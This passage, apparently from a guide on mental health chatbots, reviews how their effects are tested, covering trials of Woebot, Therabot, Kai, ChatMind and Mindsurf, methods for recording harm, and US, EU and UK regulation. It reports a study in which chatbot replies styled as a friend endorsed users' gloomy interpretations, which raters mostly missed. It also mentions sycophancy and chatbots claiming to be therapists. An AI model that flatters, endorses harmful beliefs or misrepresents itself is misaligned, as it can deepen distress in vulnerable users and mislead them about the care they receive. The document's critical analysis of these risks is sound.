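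These choices are hard to sustain if the company counts every departure as a loss. A woman who cancels because she now sees her friends every week looks the same in the revenue figures as one who cancels in disgust. Selling a fixed course, or charging a health service for people who recover, would reward the company when people leave because they are doing better. The company can also ask people why they are leaving and, if they agree, contact them three months later to find out how they are.

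## Testing whether the software helps

A company that contacts former users and finds them well still can't tell whether its product helped, because some of them would have recovered anyway. To find out, it needs a randomised trial. In most trials so far, chatbot users ended up somewhat less depressed than people on a waiting list. Only a few trials have compared a chatbot with other kinds of help, and their results are mixed.

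### What user ratings miss

Many developers start with user ratings, which are quick and cheap to collect. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ratings detect replies that could strengthen a feedback loop. The researchers had GPT-5.6 reply three times to each of 2,991 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, once with no special instructions, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other LLMs then scored the replies for three kinds of behaviour, which the researchers call soothing, reframing and endorsing.

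Suppose the woman who stopped seeing her friends after losing her job writes that Amira is ignoring her. The reply "That sounds lonely" soothes her, while "Could she just be busy?" reframes the situation. "She's obviously dropped you" endorses her interpretation and gives her a reason to stay at home.

The friend and therapist versions both soothed more than the version without instructions. But the friend version endorsed more (by 0.21 standard deviations) and reframed slightly less, while the therapist version reframed more (by 0.22) and endorsed slightly less.

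The researchers then showed some of the replies to 94 American adults, who found the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Two clinically trained raters had agreed on 30 instances of endorsement in these replies. By majority vote, the adults spotted only 18 of them (60%, 95% interval 42 to 75%), but they spotted 86% of the instances of soothing.

Endorsement is hard to judge, and even the trained raters agreed on it only moderately (0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement). It can also be the right response, for example when someone has been treated unfairly. The participants were reading replies to strangers, and the study didn't measure whether endorsement made anyone feel worse. Still, a developer comparing the friend's and the therapist's ratings would have no reason to prefer the therapist.

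Ratings can also reflect brief relief, and they leave out people who have already quit. Whether people follow the advice is a poor substitute measure, since most participants in the trial by Luettgau and colleagues followed the chatbot's advice without a clear gain in well-being.

### What a sound trial needs

The best comparison for a chatbot is whatever people would otherwise use. Comparing it with a waitlist shows whether it is better than waiting. Comparing it with a workbook that has the same exercises shows whether the conversation adds anything, and comparing it with ChatGPT shows whether a purpose-built product is worth its price.

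These tougher comparisons need bigger trials, because two kinds of help usually differ less than help and no help. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d, a simple trial needs roughly

people per group = 16 / d²

That is 64 people per group for an effect of 0.5, but 400 for an effect of 0.2.

Participants also shouldn't know which treatment the researchers hope will do better, since most of these trials rely on people's own reports of their symptoms. People on a waitlist know they have no chatbot, but researchers can hide which of two chatbots a person is using. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention*, 160 adults used either a rule-based chatbot or a version of it with generative AI for two weeks, without knowing which they had. When participants can't be kept from knowing, a clinician who doesn't know who had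 the chatbot can interview everyone at the end.

Researchers should measure symptoms again several months later, to see whether people have learned something or only felt better while they had company. They also have to account for everyone who started. Suppose they give 100 people a chatbot and 100 people a workbook:

| | Started | Finished | Halved their symptoms | Share of finishers | Share of everyone |
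|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 100 | 40 | 24 | 60% | 24% |
| Workbook | 100 | 90 | 22 | 24% | 22% |

The chatbot looks far better among people who finished, perhaps only because the people it didn't help gave up. Almost all of its advantage disappears if we count everyone who dropped out as a non-responder, as Cuijpers and colleagues did for therapy. This may be too harsh, because some people leave when they feel better, but it prevents a product from looking more effective by driving people away.

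### Woebot, the first to be tested

In 2017 researchers published the first randomised trial of a mental health chatbot. They gave 70 students either Woebot, a rule-based chatbot that taught CBT skills, or written information about depression. After two weeks the Woebot group was less depressed than the other group, with an effect size of about 0.44, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*. Anxiety did not clearly differ between the groups.

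Giving the other students something to read made this a slightly tougher comparison than a waitlist. But the trial was small and short, and one of the researchers, Alison Darcy, had founded the company behind Woebot.

The company closed the app in June 2025. Darcy blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the US Food and Drug Administration's requirements, which the agency had not yet worked out for products that use LLMs.

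### Therabot

Researchers at Dartmouth College trained Therabot, an LLM chatbot, on dialogues prepared by experts. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, 2025) reports the first randomised trial of a generative chatbot built for therapy. The team recruited 210 adults through online adverts. All had significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder, and many had more than one.

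The researchers gave 106 people Therabot and put 104 on a waitlist. For four weeks the app prompted users every day, and for another four they could use it without prompts. On average, people used it for just over six hours and sent 260 messages. Only seven people dropped out, which is unusually few for a trial of an app.

The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* gives the depression results for both groups in PHQ-9 points.

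| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | Therabot | Waitlist | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | 6.13 | 2.63 | 3.50 |
| After 8 weeks | 7.93 | 4.22 | 3.71 |

The effect size for anxiety was 0.84 after four weeks and 0.79 after eight. For worries about weight it was 0.82 after four weeks and 0.63 after eight (95% interval 0.07 to 1.18). The people in this last group were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have an established one, as *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* points out, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot can treat eating disorders.

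### Why a 51% fall is not a 51% effect

Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) leads its results with a 51% fall in depression symptoms among Therabot users, and falls of 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns about weight and body image. Many reports have repeated these figures. The percentages measure only the change in the treated group, and the waitlist group also improved.

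If a fall of 7.93 points is 51%, Therabot users must have started at about 15.5. For people starting from the same score:

with Therabot: 7.93 / 15.5 ≈ 51%

on the waitlist: 4.22 / 15.5 ≈ 27%

difference ≈ 24 percentage points

So slightly less than half of the Therabot users' improvement went beyond the waitlist group's. Even that part can't all be credited to the therapy, because the users also got daily attention and expected to feel better.

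The advantage is still substantial. Dividing the 3.5-point difference at four weeks by the spread of people's changes gives an effect size of about 0.58, and the published analysis, which uses a statistical model, gives about 0.85. Nobody in the trial had cognitive therapy, so the trial could not test one researcher's claim, quoted in Dartmouth's press release, that the results are comparable to those of the best cognitive therapy. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with in-person treatment of similar length.

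### The staff behind the chatbot

Trained staff checked Therabot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in 28 times for 106 users, 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. A public service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 interventions over a similar period if its users and chatbot behaved the same way. The trial tested Therabot with this supervision, so it doesn't show how well the software would work if a company released it alone.

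As of August 2026, Therabot was available only in approved research studies, and its developers couldn't say whether or when the public would get it, according to Valley News (2026). Michael Heinz, who led the trial, told the newspaper that some users had become attached and were disappointed when it ended. His team now builds a formal handover into the end of each study.

The team is also testing a version for people with cannabis use disorder who are anxious or depressed. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Use of a Generative AI (Gen-AI) Chatbot for Anxiety and Depression* lists the US National Institutes of Health among the funders. In the planned trial, 15 people will use the chatbot for four weeks, with no control group, according to *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression in people with cannabis use disorder*. This design can show whether people find the chatbot usable, but not whether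 it works.

### A chatbot against a workbook

Limbic Care is an app that uses an LLM to guide people through CBT exercises. In a trial, its maker gave 540 adults with raised anxiety or depression either the app or a digital workbook for six weeks. App users came back 2.4 times as often and spent 3.8 times as long on the material, but overall their symptoms did not clearly improve more than those of workbook users.

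Conversation evidently made the exercises more attractive, which may help people who would never open a workbook. But a company that measured only use would have overstated the app's success. The researchers also found signs of a larger benefit among people who chose the app's more clinical features. These people may have been different from the start, so a new trial would have to assign those features at random to test whether they caused the benefit.

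### A chatbot against group therapy

*Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* (Dolan, 2026) describes a much larger trial among Israeli students with mild to moderate distress. Researchers assigned 336 students to Kai, a chatbot that works through ordinary messaging apps; 331 to weekly group therapy with psychologists; and 328 to a waitlist. After 12 weeks, anxiety had fallen more in the Kai group than in either of the others, and depression had fallen more than in the waitlist group. Post-traumatic stress was about the same in all three.

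Kai did better than group therapy led by licensed psychologists, but in this trial the group therapy did not clearly reduce anxiety more than waiting did. Perhaps the groups didn't suit these students, or a fixed weekly session was less useful than a chatbot during a period of national stress. Either way, the result doesn't show how Kai would compare with effective therapy.

Students with Kai also reported greater well-being, and this lasted for three months after the programme. Many participants had stopped answering by then, so the lasting benefit is less certain than the immediate one. All the outcomes were self-reported. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is chief psychologist at Kai.ai.

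### A therapy chatbot against ChatGPT

Someone deciding whether to pay for a therapy app may want to know whether it is better than the general-purpose chatbot already on their phone. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*. For three weeks, 44 people used ChatMind, an LLM app based on solution-focused therapy, which helps people find small steps towards their goals. Another 60 talked to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

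| Comparison | Extra fall in PHQ-9 | Effect size (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatMind and questionnaires only | 2.67 | 0.47 (0.11 to 0.84) |
| ChatGPT and questionnaires only | 2.47 | 0.44 (0.06 to 0.82) |
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.03 (−0.39 to 0.46) |

ChatMind's effect almost disappeared when it was compared with ChatGPT instead of no help. The two may still differ in how well they work, because the groups were so small that the trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.6 or more. The interval is consistent with a moderate advantage for either one.

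The evidence that either chatbot helped is also fairly weak. Neither clearly improved anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Both falls in PHQ-9 scores were below the 3.3 points the researchers treat as the smallest change that matters to patients. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, although ChatMind users had to enter a promotional code to start.

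The paper also gives conflicting dropout figures. According to the text, 64% of the ChatMind group completed the final survey, but a table lists 66% of the group as dropouts. The main analysis included everyone who had filled in the first questionnaire, which helps, but with this much missing data the result depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions about the people who left.

### Six months with an app in Mexico

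The largest of these trials followed people for much longer. *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026) studied 1,964 Mexican women with mild to severe distress. Half received free access to Mindsurf, an app that combines an AI chatbot with a mood diary and guided exercises based on CBT, and the other half waited six months for access. The researchers chose women with low or middle incomes and no postgraduate education, who are likely to have trouble getting therapy.

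Over the six months, women with the app scored 0.29 standard deviations better on a combined measure of mental health. At the follow-ups, 50% of them had at least moderate depression, compared with 62% of the others. They also slept about ten minutes longer a night and missed slightly less work. Economists and mental health experts whom the team had asked to predict the benefit expected less than half as much.

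Angelucci and colleagues found that depression scores fell by about 1.5 points more with the app. They describe this as similar to Therabot's effect, but Therabot's advantage over its waitlist was 3.5 points, more than twice as large. The two trials used slightly different questionnaires and very different participants, so the difference isn't good evidence that Therabot is the better product.

The women soon used Mindsurf much less:

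| Time since getting access | Share using the app that week |
|---|---|
| Week 1 | 82% |
| Week 4 | 56% |
| Week 8 | 36% |
| Week 26 | 10% |

On average, the women spent only about four hours in total on the app, yet most of the benefit remained at six months. After three months, the researchers randomly chose half of the women with the app and extended their access for another three months. These women used the app 39% more, with no further improvement in mental health. This is consistent with the app teaching skills that people keep using without it. Women with the app did report more breathing exercises, journaling and regular bedtimes, although the trial doesn't prove that these habits caused the improvement.

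Access to the app also led more women to seek therapy. Women with access were 35% more likely than the waiting group to have seen a therapist in the past month, and the gap grew from 3 percentage points after one month to 8 after six. Almost none of them found a therapist through the app. The increase was concentrated among women who started with moderate or severe distress, who may have become well enough to arrange appointments. Therapy explained at most 5% of the app's benefit. In the Kai trial, by contrast, chatbot users became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. Developers therefore need to measure how their software affects whether people seek therapy.

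The trial's main weakness is that it compared the app with a waitlist. In trials of therapy for depression, effects are about 0.32 larger against a waitlist than against care as usual, and that difference is as large as Mindsurf's whole effect. But the women on the waitlist were free to find other help for six months, and the difference between the groups persisted long after most women in the app group had stopped using it, so expectation alone is unlikely to explain it. The trial also didn't test the chatbot separately from the diary and exercises, so an app with no AI might have produced some of the benefit, as in the RESiLIENT trial.

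Angelucci and colleagues estimate that the benefits were worth about 400 times the cost. Nearly all of that comes from valuing a year of healthy life at $100,000, and they leave out the cost of the extra therapy. Including it lowers the figure to 65 times. The estimate based on fewer missed workdays, about six times the cost, uses less generous assumptions.

### Weaker designs and a disappointing result

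A six-week trial of Flourish, the app that let its users say goodbye, included 486 American students. Those who used it reported more positive feelings and less loneliness than students without it. The trial measured well-being in a general student population, so it provides little evidence about treating depression. The app's founders were among the researchers.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 305 users of Ash, a publicly available therapy chatbot, for ten weeks. Depression fell by 0.93 standard deviations, which looks better than any of the randomised results above, but the study had no control group. All the users had raised scores when they joined, so some improvement was likely anyway. The study also excluded anyone who never filled in a second questionnaire, so it missed people who disliked Ash and quit immediately.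 Even among those who remained, the researchers classed 48% as non-responders.

Chatbots have not helped in every new trial. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that giving pregnant women and new mothers a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) probably describes the same trial, so the two reports should count as one result. Shroff calls the tool a health chatbot, and a chatbot that mostly answers health questions may do less for mood than one that teaches CBT.

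The table puts the trials side by side.

| Chatbot | People | Comparison | Length | Main result | Funding or company ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot (2017) | 70 students | Written information | 2 weeks | Less depression (d ≈ 0.44) | Company's founder was an author |
| Limbic Care (2024) | 540 adults | Digital workbook | 6 weeks | More use, no clear overall difference in symptoms | Maker ran the trial |
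| Therabot (2025) | 210 adults | Waitlist | 8 weeks | PHQ-9 fell 3.7 points more | Dartmouth College, which built it |
| Flourish (2025) | 486 students | No app | 6 weeks | More positive feelings, less loneliness | Founders were authors |
| Ash (2025) | 305 adults | None | 10 weeks | Depression fell (0.93 SD, before to after) | Maker employs two of the authors |
| Kai (2026) | 995 students | Group therapy or waitlist | 12 weeks | Less anxiety than in either group | Lead author works for the maker |
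| ChatMind (2026) | 147 adults | ChatGPT or questionnaires only | 3 weeks | Less depression than with questionnaires, no clear difference from ChatGPT | Recruited partly through another app from its parent company |
| Mindsurf (2026) | 1,964 women | Six-month wait | 6 months | Mental health 0.29 SD better | The Agency Fund, a charitable funder |

Psychotherapy researchers tend to get results that favour the treatment they believe in, and developers are probably no different, though company ties don't make a result wrong. The Mindsurf researchers declared no financial interest in the app, which is another reason to give their trial more weight than most.

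### What the trials show together

In March 2026, a team led by Jun-Seok Sohn pooled 39 randomised trials of chatbots. SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) reports that chatbots reduced depression, with an effect size of 0.31 (38 trials, 7,401 people), and anxiety, with an effect size of 0.28 (34 trials, 7,621 people). The effects were strongest in people who already had symptoms.

An effect of 0.31 is about 1.5 points on the PHQ-9 if scores have a standard deviation of 5. In the control groups of therapy trials, 19% of people halved their symptoms. If the same share would do so without a chatbot, and scores follow a bell curve, about 28% would halve their symptoms with one, which is roughly one extra person in eleven. With therapy, it was about one extra person in five.

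Unguided online courses have almost the same effect on depression as chatbots, between about 0.22 and 0.31. On average, these trials provide no evidence that talking to a chatbot works better than reading the same kind of advice on a web page, and the Limbic Care trial suggests the same. This could change, because the average includes many older rule-based products, and Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that generative chatbots may have larger effects.

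Even the small average may be too high. Sohn's team judged 35 of the 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, largely because participants knew which treatment they had. Excluding those leaves only four trials, too few to give a reliable estimate. The team also found signs that trials with disappointing depression results had gone unpublished.

The average also mixes comparisons with very different meanings. The trials described above suggest how much this matters:

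| Comparison | Example | Advantage for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Therabot | 0.58 to 0.85, depending on the calculation |
| Waiting | Mindsurf | about 0.3 |
| Questionnaires only | ChatMind | 0.47 |
| Digital workbook | Limbic Care | no clear difference |
| Another chatbot | ChatMind and ChatGPT | 0.03 |

The products and participants differ from row to row, so the table is only a rough guide. But two rows cover ChatMind with the same participants, and the effect is moderate in one and almost zero in the other.

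Few trials last long enough to show whether benefits endure. Angelucci and colleagues describe an earlier meta-analysis in which the typical trial lasted four weeks and had 148 participants, mostly students. Another meta-analysis, by Zhong and colleagues in 2024, found that chatbots had no substantial effect on depression or anxiety at the three-month follow-up. Mindsurf's six-month result is more encouraging, but it comes from one trial.

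The newest review, *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026), similarly found that generative AI modestly reduced depression in trials, but that the trials were too weak to show whether the technology itself was responsible. If so, a health service has some reason to try offering a chatbot to people waiting for therapy, but little reason to replace the therapy with it.

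### Where the 16% figure comes from

Articles about AI therapy often claim that only 16% of LLM chatbots for mental health have had rigorous testing. Many took the figure from a citation in the opening of the paper on exposure therapy by Suhas and colleagues. SmarterArticles traces it to a 2025 review by Yining Hua and colleagues in the journal *World Psychiatry*.

Hua's team sorted 160 studies of mental health chatbots, published between 2020 and 2024, into three stages. First-stage studies test whether the software works technically, second-stage studies whether people will use it, and third-stage studies whether users' symptoms improve. Of the studies of LLM chatbots, 16% had reached the third stage and 77% were still at the first. Across all 160 studies, including those of rule-based chatbots, 47% had reached the third stage.

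The 16% is therefore a share of published studies. Most apps in an app store have no published study, so the share of products with evidence is probably much lower. But the review stops in 2024, before the trials of Therabot, Kai and Mindsurf came out. Reaching the third stage also means only that researchers measured symptoms, even if they did so badly or the results were disappointing. For someone choosing a tool, a trial of that particular product, in the version now on sale, is more useful than the percentage.

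### Recording harm

A treatment can improve average symptom scores while harming some people. In August 2026, Alexander Diel, Pim Cuijpers and colleagues published a review of the ways LLM chatbots might damage mental health. They searched through 3,137 papers, kept 119, and listed 22 types of harm in five categories, but they described much of the thinking about these harms as speculative. SmarterArticles reports that the reviewers couldn't say how often even false information, bias and sycophancy occur, or how they affect users.

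Trials could supply those numbers if researchers looked for harm as carefully as they look for benefit. They would decide beforehand what counts as harm, such as a rise of five points on the PHQ-9, new suicidal thoughts, a hospital visit, lost sleep or growing dependence on the chatbot. They would then ask everyone about these, including the control group and people who had left the trial. Without the control group's figures, they can't tell harm caused by the chatbot from problems that would have happened anyway.

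The trials so far have used less thorough methods. Kuta and colleagues report no safety incidents, but they relied on ChatGPT's built-in protections and had no detailed record of how people used it. Staff in the Therabot trial could see problems as they arose. The Ash researchers reviewed the 76 of 7,493 sessions that the software had flagged as a possible crisis, and checked 1,200 sessions for missed crises without finding any. That is reassuring, but it shows only that the software probably missed a crisis in fewer than about 0.25% of sessions. At that upper limit, it would have missed about 19 crises, compared with the 76 possible crises it flagged.

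Angelucci and colleagues couldn't read the women's conversations, so they looked for harm in the scores. Severe depression was less common with the app (7.5% compared with 10%), so the app didn't increase it overall. But the figures would be the same if the app had relieved severe depression in 4.5 women in every 100 and caused it in another 2. To rule that out, researchers would need to follow up the women who got worse and ask what had happened.

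Most trials are too small to detect rare harms. If none of the 106 people given a chatbot attempts suicide, the true rate could still be nearly 3%. About 3,000 users would have to go without an event before a rate above one in 1,000 became unlikely, so developers have to keep counting these events after release.

Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to come to harm. Hull and colleagues excluded people with psychosis or active suicidal thoughts, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. This protects participants, but the results can't show that a chatbot is safe for the excluded people, who can download the same app without being screened. Before a public release, a developer needs either a reliable way to identify these users or a closely supervised trial that includes them.

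## Meeting legal requirements before release

A developer who has tested a chatbot and set up a way to transfer users to a person must still check whether releasing it is legal. In the United States, that depends largely on what the company claims the product does. The same software can count as a wellness app, a medical device or an unlicensed therapy service. State rules have also changed quickly since 2025.

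### How one sentence changes the category

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, including a mental disorder. It mostly does not regulate low-risk wellness apps, which offer general help with things like stress or habits. States regulate therapy itself by licensing therapists, and they can fine anyone who offers therapy without a licence.

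Suppose a company's chatbot app guides users through behavioural activation. The company could use any of these sentences in its app store listing without changing the software. The last two columns give only likely results, because nobody has tested these exact sentences.

| Sentence in the app store | Under federal law | In Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| "Plan small activities and see how your mood changes." | Wellness app | Self-help, which the law exempts |
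| "Treats depression in six weeks." | Medical device | Unlicensed therapy |
| "Your AI therapist, day and night." | Unclear without a claim about a disorder | Unlicensed therapy |

The Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy or psychotherapy services". Materials lose this exemption if they use the word "treats".

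Careful wording doesn't guarantee legal compliance, though. The FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design as well as its adverts. Illinois defines therapy to include services that "improve" mental health, which could cover the first sentence too, and a court might decide that a chatbot that holds conversations isn't "materials". If a user asks the chatbot whether it is a therapist and it says yes, the company may also have broken Nevada's ban on implying that it is one.

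General-purpose chatbots don't fit these categories well. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* argues that people regularly use LLMs as mental health tools, whether or not their makers intended it. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the plaintiff alleges that OpenAI's product broke California law by advising him on treatment.

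### What the FDA has done

GAO found that the FDA had authorised no chatbot for mental health care by November 2026, though the FDA has authorised many other AI devices. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, counts 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list of AI devices, none of them for a generative AI product that treats a mental health condition. The FDA also clears mental health software that isn't conversational AI, such as Motivista, a prescription program for some symptoms of schizophrenia that it cleared in July 2026.

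On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its outside advisers to consider a hypothetical chatbot that could diagnose and treat major depression in adults and children. Craven (2025) reports in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel* that the advisers seemed shocked and at times lost for words. Mondaq's *FDA seeks guidance from the Digital Health Advisory Committee* reports that experts wanted a clearer line between medical devices and wellness products, and wanted devices that people buy themselves treated separately from those a clinician prescribes and oversees.

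In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, to gather views. It creates no new rules. The paper proposes judging a function's risk by how strongly the function directs what people do and how much harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the first measure ranges from information that doesn't direct the user, to information that does, to actions the software takes with or without supervision.

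A chatbot that explains why people with insomnia spend too long in bed would be near the bottom of that scale, and one that tells a user to go to bed at 1 a.m. would be higher. That instruction is far riskier for someone with bipolar disorder, so the developer can't assess the risk without knowing who will use the product.

The FDA's discussion paper leaves open which functions count as devices and how much evidence each level of risk would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy may be months or years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, a plan in 2021, and the main guidance years later.

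Two parts of the FDA's paper should still affect what developers do now. First, the FDA wants the maker of the finished product to evaluate it, even when another company supplies the model, and asks how makers would detect and respond to changes in that model. Second, it asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release if the product is closely monitored afterwards. That would get products to patients sooner, but early users would bear more of the risk.

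Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, healthcare providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments. Several groups had stated their positions in response to earlier FDA requests. Public Citizen, a consumer group, complained that the agency had cleared other digital mental health devices after limited review. Stanford HAI and its partners recommended that developers design chatbots to prevent sycophancy and one-sided emotional attachment.

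### A pilot without prior authorisation

In its TEMPO pilot, the FDA also lets a few companies offer devices without enforcing certain requirements, including authorisation before sale. The pilot covers devices used in a new payment scheme that rewards providers when patients improve. The scheme is part of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for people over 65. In return, the companies collect data on how patients do. The FDA's *Participant Selected for TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* (2026) states that the FDA has not yet evaluated whether the devices work for these uses.

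By late August 2026 the pilot had four participants, two of them in mental health. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic will offer Unpacked, in which an AI voice agent delivers CBT by telephone to people with anxiety or depression, with a clinician overseeing it. The other mental health company, SonderMind, plans an app for adults to use alongside therapy or medication. People with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder are not supposed to use the app.

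Manatt's *Access Unlocked Part 2* adds that patients must give enhanced consent and that the FDA may admit up to ten behavioural health manufacturers to the pilot. The pilot could reveal safety problems that small trials miss. But the FDA would still need a control group to find out whether Unpacked works. A company that joins the pilot can't truthfully advertise its product as FDA-authorised.

### What the states require

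American legislatures considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services. The table covers the main laws on AI therapy and the two best-known laws on companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Most of the table comes from *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's survey that links to each statute.

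| State | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | May 2025 | Mental health chatbots are legal but must disclose that they are AI. Companies can't sell what users type or use it to target adverts. |
| Nevada | July 2025 | No AI "specifically programmed" to do a mental health professional's work, and no claims that an AI is a therapist or doctor |
| Illinois | August 2025 | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy, and they can't let AI conduct it |
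| New York | November 2025 | Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI and refer suicidal users to crisis services |
| California | January 2026 | Similar rules for companion chatbots |
| Rhode Island | June 2026 | Almost the same as Illinois |
| Tennessee | July 2026 | No advertising an AI as a qualified mental health professional |
| Vermont | Passed June 2026 | No therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it |

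The maximum fine per violation is $2,500 in Utah, $5,000 in Tennessee, $10,000 in Illinois and $15,000 in Nevada. If Nevada counted each of 1,000 users as a violation, a company could owe $15 million. Tennessee also lets individuals sue.

Counts of these laws differ. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Colorado and Maine, which Moen doesn't list among the states with AI therapy laws. It also includes Tennessee, although that state's law restricts only what companies claim. A developer should therefore read the statute for each state where the product will be available.

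California nearly joined the stricter group. Its legislature passed SB 903, which would have banned AI from providing or advertising therapy. The vote was 40 to 0 in the Senate and 74 to 1 in the Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026) reports that he signed another bill, AB 1979, which clinics in California should check before using AI.

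### What Illinois allows a clinic to do

A licensed therapist in Illinois may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes. If the software works from a recorded or transcribed session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing what it is for and get the client's agreement. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as agreement.

The therapist can't let AI make independent decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or "detect emotions or mental states". The last ban may go further than legislators intended. Read literally, it could stop a clinic from using software that checks messages for suicidal thoughts.

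The law is also unclear about arrangements like the one in the Stockholm trial, where AI drafted feedback and a psychologist checked it. It bans AI treatment recommendations that a professional hasn't reviewed, which suggests that reviewed ones are allowed. But it also limits AI to support tasks that don't involve therapeutic communication, and written feedback on someone's exposure homework is surely therapeutic communication. Unpacked looks harder to defend, because its AI talks to patients directly. State law still applies despite the FDA's decision not to enforce its own rules.

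A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would create a limited exemption for research. Without one, researchers may be unable to run trials there that could show whether the restrictions are justified.

### Whether federal law could override the states

Moen found no federal statute on AI therapy as of late October 2026. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws in the table remain binding unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them. Companies could also argue that banning therapeutic conversation restricts free speech. A developer who ignores a state law because it might be struck down is taking a large risk to release slightly earlier.

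Congress could instead add its own rules. A Congressional Research Service report (Greene-Sanders, 2026) lists options such as limits on AI companions for minors, prompts to take breaks, and funding for long-term studies.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU also classifies software by its intended purpose. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software intended to treat a disorder is a medical device, and software that informs decisions about treatment usually needs approval from an independent body before sale. The EU's AI Act applies whether or not a chatbot is a medical device. It requires companies to make clear that people are talking to an AI, and it bans systems that cause significant harm by manipulating people or exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability.

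A new EU directive on defective products applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product and covers medically recognised psychological harm. OpenAI and the families suing it in California are disputing whether its software is a product or a service, a question the directive largely settles in the EU.

In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published guidance on digital mental health tools in 2025. Whether a tool counts as a medical device depends on its purpose and how much the software does. A digital leaflet about depression isn't a device, but a chatbot that adapts treatment to the user's symptoms probably is. UK law protects titles such as "clinical psychologist" but not "therapist" or "counsellor", so a ban based on licensing, like the one in Illinois, would be hard to apply there.

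### The dispute over bans

Supporters of bans argue that ill people shouldn't be test subjects for unproven treatment. Unlike a chatbot, a licensed therapist has clinical training, a duty of confidentiality and a licence that can be revoked. The American Psychological Association advises people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps for psychological treatment, and asks developers to prevent unhealthy dependence, protect users' data and add safeguards for young people. GAO reports that experts consider it too early to replace professional care with any chatbot, and that claims about therapeutic methods can mislead users into expecting comparable care.

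Opponents reply that few people are choosing between a chatbot and a good therapist. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, promotes SB 903 but concedes that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, from the Reason Foundation, argues that Nevada may deny its residents a safe and effective new treatment. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, adds that chatbots which only teach coping skills aren't medical devices, and that treating them as medical devices would raise costs and make them harder to get.

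Trials have yet to show that therapy chatbots are "safe and effective," but opponents of bans are right that the bans are uneven. Nevada's applies to software "specifically programmed" for mental health care, so a company that builds and tests a CBT chatbot can break the law, while people in Nevada can still talk to ChatGPT about their depression.

Who is right depends on what people do when a ban removes a purpose-built tool. The ban helps those who find a therapist instead. Those who switch to a general-purpose chatbot may lose little benefit, since ChatMind did no better than ChatGPT against depression, but they also gain no protection. Researchers could find out which happens by comparing chatbot use, therapy appointments and emergency visits in Illinois and a neighbouring state before and after August 2025.

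Rules against false claims are the easiest to justify, because they stop companies from misrepresenting a tool while leaving it available. Utah's disclosure rules and limits on selling data also place little burden on users. A ban on AI treatment under a clinician's supervision is harder to justify, because it prevents one of the safer ways to test whether the treatment works.

### A checklist for developers and clinics

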